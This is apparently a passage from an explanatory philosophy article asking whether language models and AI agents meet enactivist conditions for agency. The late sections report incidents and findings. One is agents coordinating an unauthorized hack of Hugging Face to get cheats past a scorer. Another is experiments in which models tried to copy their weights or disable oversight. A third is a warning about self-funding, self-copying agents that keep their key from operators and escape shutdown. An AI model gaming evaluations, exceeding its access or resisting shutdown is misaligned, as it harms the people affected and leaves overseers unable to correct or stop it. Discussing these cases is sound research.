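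1. State what needs explaining, such as how the robot keeps working for a year, and where its boundary is supposed to be.
2. Identify the parts that channel faster processes, and measure how long each part lasts.
3. Draw a diagram of which parts make or repair which others, and mark everything that people supply.
4. Damage one part and check whether the effects match the diagram. Compare them with the effects of similar damage elsewhere, in case any damage would have done the same.
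5. See whether the robot restores the part without help.
6. Repeat the analysis with other plausible boundaries and timescales.

A robot whose engineers secretly replaced its circuits each night would pass a casual inspection but fail at step 5. If it passed only when we counted its engineers as part of it, step 6 should show this.

They also propose a score, the Semantic Closure Index, for how far a system maintains its own "interpreters", the structures that turn a signal into a useful response. Each interpreter has a weight that reflects how much the system's survival depends on it:

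index = weight of the working interpreters that the system maintains itself ÷ weight of all its interpreters

Suppose a robot depends on a battery gauge, a touch-sensitive skin and a camera, weighted 5, 3 and 2 respectively. If it can rebuild only its skin, it scores 3/10 = 0.3. If it learns to rebuild the gauge as well, it scores 8/10 = 0.8. This makes the self-production requirement a matter of degree, but the score depends on how investigators set the weights and draw the boundary. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore also recommend reporting the evidence for each constraint separately.

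A test for agency must also check for anticipation. Suppose the robot keeps a record of wear and makes spare gears before the old ones fail. Investigators would first ask whether the record helps them predict the robot's future condition better than its present damage does. They would then scramble the record and see whether the robot copes worse than it does after other damage of similar severity. Both tests are needed because a record could predict wear without affecting what the robot does. A maintenance schedule that an engineer wrote and kept up to date would not count even if it passed both tests, because the robot has to maintain the anticipatory structure itself.

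López-Díaz and Gershenson call these measures preliminary, and most still need trials on real systems. But the two researchers do say what would count against their theory. Chemists have made plastic-like vesicles, tiny closed compartments that grow and reproduce without being alive. The measures would be too permissive if these vesicles scored as strong agents, and too weak if groups of living cells that reorganize themselves scored no higher than fixed regulators.

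Xenobots, small living machines that researchers build from frog cells, would be a particularly revealing test of whether a machine can have something at stake. They are artefacts, but their cells already produce themselves, so Moreno and Etxeberria's objection to inert parts does not apply. A xenobot as a whole may still have nothing at stake, because each cell might be maintaining only itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson suggest disturbing the group in a way it has not met before and seeing whether it can repair or rebuild the links between what it senses and what it does.

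## Whether language models and AI agents meet the conditions

A language model is a neural network trained on a huge quantity of text to predict the next word in a passage. During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the real word and slightly adjusts the network to reduce the error, known as the loss. Further training rewards answers that people or other models rate highly. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its reply roughly a word at a time, adding each word to the text before it predicts the next.

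In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions for agency to language models. They conclude that the models fail the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fail the asymmetry condition. Xabier Barandiaran was the lead author of the 2009 definition, so he is well placed to apply it.

### The verdict on each condition

On individuality, they argue that a model does not produce or maintain itself, because people build it and keep it running. They also find it hard to say what the system would be. It could be the text passing through the model, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which runs just as well whatever it processes.

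Their main reason for thinking the model lacks normativity is that nothing in it deteriorates if it answers badly. The loss, the standard it learned from, also came from outside. They see a symptom of this in how models handle mistakes. A model can often find an error in its own answer when asked to check, but otherwise it continues as if the answer were right.

On asymmetry, they describe a chatbot as reactive. A prompt starts it, it stops when the reply is complete, and it retains only the text of the conversation. They compare it to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his plans. But the model's own words become part of its input, which gives it some influence over its course, so they count this as a partial failure.

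Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish an operation, whose end someone else defines, from an action, whose end the agent defines. Summarizing a report is an action when a person does it and an operation when a model does. They do not conclude that language models are trivial, however. They call a chatbot an "interlocutor automaton", or a "library-that-talks", because it lets people converse with a vast body of human writing. Its output is purpose-structured because people wrote the training text for their own purposes. For example, a model's letter of complaint is organized around getting a refund, although the model does not want one. The output is also purpose-bounded, because later training keeps it within limits that people accept.

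### Agents that keep running

Most AI agents in 2026 are language models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming console. They can work for hours on one task. Barandiaran and Almendros discuss early versions of these agents, though not all of their reasons apply to the agents equally well.

| Reason for denying agency | Does it apply to a long-running agent? |
|---|---|
| It retains nothing from earlier work | No, if it saves notes and reads them later |
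| It acts only when prompted | Partly: a person usually sets the task, but the agent may take many steps without another prompt |
| It does not notice its mistakes unless asked | Often not: an agent that runs its own code can read the error message and try again |
| It is hard to say what the system is | Yes, even more so, because notes, tools and extra copies of the model could all be part of it |
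| People build and maintain it | Yes |
| It does not run down if it does badly | Yes |
| Its standard came from outside | Yes, but this alone does not show that the standard isn't its own |

Rafiee and Sutton argue that language models cannot evaluate their own outputs without an external signal. This is a weak objection to an agent with tools, because an animal also depends on its surroundings to learn that it has failed.

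The case for asymmetry is much stronger for AI agents than for chatbots. An agent that cannot open a file may install a program that reads it, which changes how the agent can interact with its environment, much as a cell does by adding transport proteins. However, the full 2009 definition requires such a change to help maintain the agent's own processes, whereas installing the program only helps finish the task.

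Barandiaran and Almendros also worried that mistakes would accumulate when agents worked without supervision. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects itself, it has a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. Agents have since become much better at long tasks. But their worry was about whether these systems could perform like agents, which they treat as a separate question from whether the systems are agents.

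An agent's memory may provide the best case for its individuality. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a self-sustaining network of habits could be an individual without a metabolism of its own. Suppose an agent has limited room for text, so it regularly summarizes its work and discards the rest. An instruction then survives only if the agent keeps copying it into the summary. If the instruction also affects what the agent copies, it helps to sustain itself, as habits do in Egbert and Barandiaran's simulated robot.

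Such an instruction would also have the robot's main shortcoming, because nothing responds when the instruction is close to disappearing. A network of notes and routines that detected its own decline and repaired itself would be a more serious candidate. Barandiaran and Almendros compare an agent's memory to a notebook, which seems right as long as the notes only serve a task.

Adding more agents does not obviously help a system meet the conditions. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that giving models different roles and letting them negotiate makes a system more complex and makes it look more like an agent, but does not make it an agent in the normative sense. One of its reasons is that the models coordinate under protocols that people designed. That reason would not apply to agents that find their own ways to coordinate, but the group would still need norms of its own.

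Enactivists have not changed their view. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) accepts Barandiaran and Almendros's conclusion and infers that a conversation with a language model cannot be participatory sense-making, in which two autonomous agents make sense of something together. It grants that the model helps to sustain the conversation, and it acknowledges a dilemma, since millions of people treat these systems as conversation partners or coworkers every day.

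### An agent with its own key and account

An artificial agent might come closer to meeting the conditions if nobody could secretly replace it and it had to pay to keep running. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built a small agent of this kind on a test version of the Solana blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly so that none of them can alter it alone.

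The agent is a neural network with 416 weights, or connection strengths. A formula derives the weights from a private key, a secret number that the agent also uses to sign its actions. The blockchain stores a fingerprint of the weights when the agent is created. At every step, the agent has to sign with its key and prove, without revealing its weights, that they still match the fingerprint. If someone substitutes different weights, the blockchain rejects the step. One agent ran for 2.36 days without a rejected step, although its host computer had to resume the run twice.

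Suzuki claims individuality for the agent only in the limited sense that others can identify it and follow it over time. He does not claim that it produces itself or has a metabolic boundary. The key doesn't even guarantee that there is only one agent, because its holder could register the same agent on another blockchain, where it would build up a separate history. In Jonas's terms, the agent's identity is still accorded to it, though by a protocol that is much harder to fool than a person.

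Suzuki describes the agent's asymmetry as partly deferred. In one extension, the agent sends a query at each step and receives a response. But its surroundings are synthetic, and in the main runs the operator also held the key used to certify what the agent "sensed".

To address the condition on norms, Suzuki added a charge of 10,000 lamports (Solana's smallest unit of currency) for every step. The blockchain rejects further steps once the agent's account falls to 10 million lamports. One agent started with 12 million, enough for 200 steps, and had 10.32 million left after 168. In a separate test, the blockchain did stop an agent whose account had fallen too low.

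This resembles hunger less than it first appears to. The money was worthless test currency supplied by the operator, and the agent could not earn more or decide how to spend it, so it was like the robust cell in the earlier example, not the adaptive one. Suzuki accepts that a stopping rule imposed from outside does not give an agent intrinsic norms, because the agent would have to produce the organization whose survival sets the norm. He calls the resulting system an "identity-bound state machine". The operator can also halt the agent by withholding its steps, or take it over by copying the key.

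An income would give such an agent something to regulate. Suzuki describes an earlier program by Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami that pays for copies of itself by selling digital collectibles. If an agent looked for work when its balance was low, it would behave much like the adaptive cell. However, it would still pay others to maintain the computers it ran on. People also buy food from others, but a person's body turns the food into more of itself.

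Suzuki warns that if an agent could earn money, reproduce and keep its key from its operator, it would escape the controls that now let one person stop it. He recommends building a way for a group to pause such agents by vote, and doing so before anyone combines these abilities.

### What persistent behaviour shows

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Their goal could have come from the task, from training or from the agents themselves, although their persistence in something nobody requested looks like evidence of a motive.

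There is good evidence that the task supplied at least part of the agents' goal. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents were trying to get the evaluation's scorer to accept cheats. The evaluation defined success as a good score, so the agents may have chosen only the means. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, distinguish this autonomy in means from autonomy in ends.

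Training may also have contributed. A model rewarded for passing tests might develop a general tendency to seek passing marks by whatever means. If so, the tendency should appear in many different tasks, and models with different training should show less of it in the same task. The role of training is still unresolved, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

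On the 2009 account, the goal would be the agents' own only if their continued organization depended on it. A low score does not damage an agent. A developer might retire an agent for scoring badly, but then only the developer's decision would link the score to the agent's survival, as the bomb did for the thermostat.

Attempts at self-preservation are more suggestive. Miehling and colleagues mention controlled experiments in which models tried to copy their own weights elsewhere or disable oversight that interfered with a goal. But any system with a long task has a reason to keep running until it finishes. Language models have also learned from many stories in which characters try to stay alive. We could test the first explanation by giving a model a task that succeeds only if it shuts down. If it still resisted, the task would be a less likely cause, but training could still explain the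 resistance.

Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, argues more generally that behaviour cannot settle whether a system is an agent, partly because people see agency too readily. Even if a system met strict behavioural criteria, Wong thinks we would stop calling it an agent if we found nothing inside it that could plausibly support agency. He objects equally to judging by internal structure alone, because that can exclude unfamiliar kinds of agent without a reason. The 2009 definition does provide a reason for such exclusions, but people who think an agent's norms can come from anywhere will not accept it.

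### Accounts on which AI systems are already agents

According to Wong's summary, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning can give a system goals of its own in some sense, because the system learns to choose outputs based on their consequences. For example, a program that earns a point for choosing the left door and nothing for choosing the right learns to go left. If we swap the rewards, it learns to go right. Its choices depend on their consequences regardless of who decided what earns a point.

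Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models, so some of these models may qualify as agents. However, a model's weights usually stay fixed once people start using it, so rewards no longer change them. Butlin's supporters could reply that an agent can act on what it has already learned, as Leonard Shelby does in the film *Memento* even though he cannot form new memories.

Miehling and colleagues propose a graded notion called functional agency, which requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. A thermostat doesn't qualify because its response is fixed. A language model qualifies to some degree because it adapts to the conversation, but they think it captures only correlations between prompts and responses. A self-driving car comes closer to representing how actions relate to outcomes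 because it models the effects of steering and braking. They say functional agency is weaker than having one's own ends, so their account is compatible with Barandiaran and Almendros's view of language models.

*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) seems to disagree with them more directly. It draws on the 2009 conditions and concludes that systems built on large models show the most agency of any AI so far. Most of the disagreement comes from two changes to those conditions. The paper interprets normativity as behaviour guided by goals, even if users set the goals, and it leaves individuality out of its final list.

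The philosopher Daniel Dennett's view challenges the 2009 account more deeply. As Wong explains, Dennett thinks a system is an agent if we need to attribute beliefs and desires to it to understand its behaviour. We can understand a thermostat from its design, but we might best predict a coding agent by saying that it wants its program to pass the tests and believes the fault is in the login page. A scientist who could calculate every physical event in the computer would still miss this pattern in the agent's behaviour. For Dennett, the pattern makes the system an agent, wherever its goals came from.

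Dennett can also account for much of what we mean by a motive of one's own. A bookkeeper and a bookkeeping program both act as if they want the accounts to balance, but the bookkeeper will leave if her salary stops. Her wider behaviour shows that she wants other things more. Dennett's disagreement with the enactivists is about two systems that behave alike in every situation even though only one of them maintains itself. Such pairs would be rare, because a self-maintaining system would behave differently if we cut off its supplies. So they may often agree in practice, provided we observe a system in enough different situations.

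Functional accounts are also more useful for anticipating harm, since an agent can do damage while pursuing a goal that someone else gave it. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the absence of self-generated norms may be a safety feature, because an agent with its own norms could revolt. That absence would not prevent harm from goals the agent is given.

*Asymmetric Communication* raises the opposite worry, that calling autonomous weapons "agents" hides the people responsible for them. This is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it does not show that the weapons are not agents. A dog is an agent on almost any account, and we still hold its owner responsible when it bites someone.

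### From norms to interests

If a machine had norms of its own, things could go well or badly for it, and we might have to take its interests into account. Environmental ethicists have debated a similar inference about organisms that cannot feel. Some hold that every organism has a good of its own, so that drought is bad for a tree whether or not anyone cares about it. They usually deny that artefacts have such a good, so in their view dropping a laptop harms only its owner.

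In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl calls this contrast a "central dogma of environmental ethics" and thinks we must re-examine it because synthetic organisms are both organisms and artefacts. *Consider the Xenobot* likewise questions environmental ethicists' almost unanimous refusal to give intelligent machines any moral standing.

In *The good of non-sentient entities*, Basl and Sandler base an organism's good on the purposes that natural selection gave it, much as the selected-effects account does for an organ's function. They see no reason to deny that a synthetic organism could have a good in a similar way. But the same reasoning implies that ordinary artefacts have a good of their own, since designers also choose parts for what they do. Basl and Sandler accept this consequence and argue that accepting it is the best solution to the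 puzzle it raises.

Someone who finds it absurd that a can opener has a good of its own could reject the premise about organisms, or could base an organism's good on self-maintenance instead of selection. On the second option, a synthetic bacterium that produced itself would have a good, but a can opener would not. That option is more natural for anyone who accepts the 2009 account, but it has to exclude flames and other simple self-maintaining systems.

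Training keeps the changes that reduce a model's errors, which is at least somewhat like selection. On Basl and Sandler's approach, a language model may therefore already have a good of its own, even though it fails the 2009 conditions. Present models have no such good on the self-maintenance approach.

Neither approach shows that a machine's good would count for much morally. Boiling pond water kills huge numbers of bacteria, and hardly anyone thinks this needs justifying. A machine that had only norms of its own would presumably have about as weak a moral claim on us as a bacterium does. Many philosophers think interests matter morally only in beings that can feel, and none of the three conditions is about feeling. A machine might therefore meet all three and feel nothing. It might also fail them and still be able to feel, unless feeling depends on having a vulnerable body to maintain,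 as Man and Damasio suspect.
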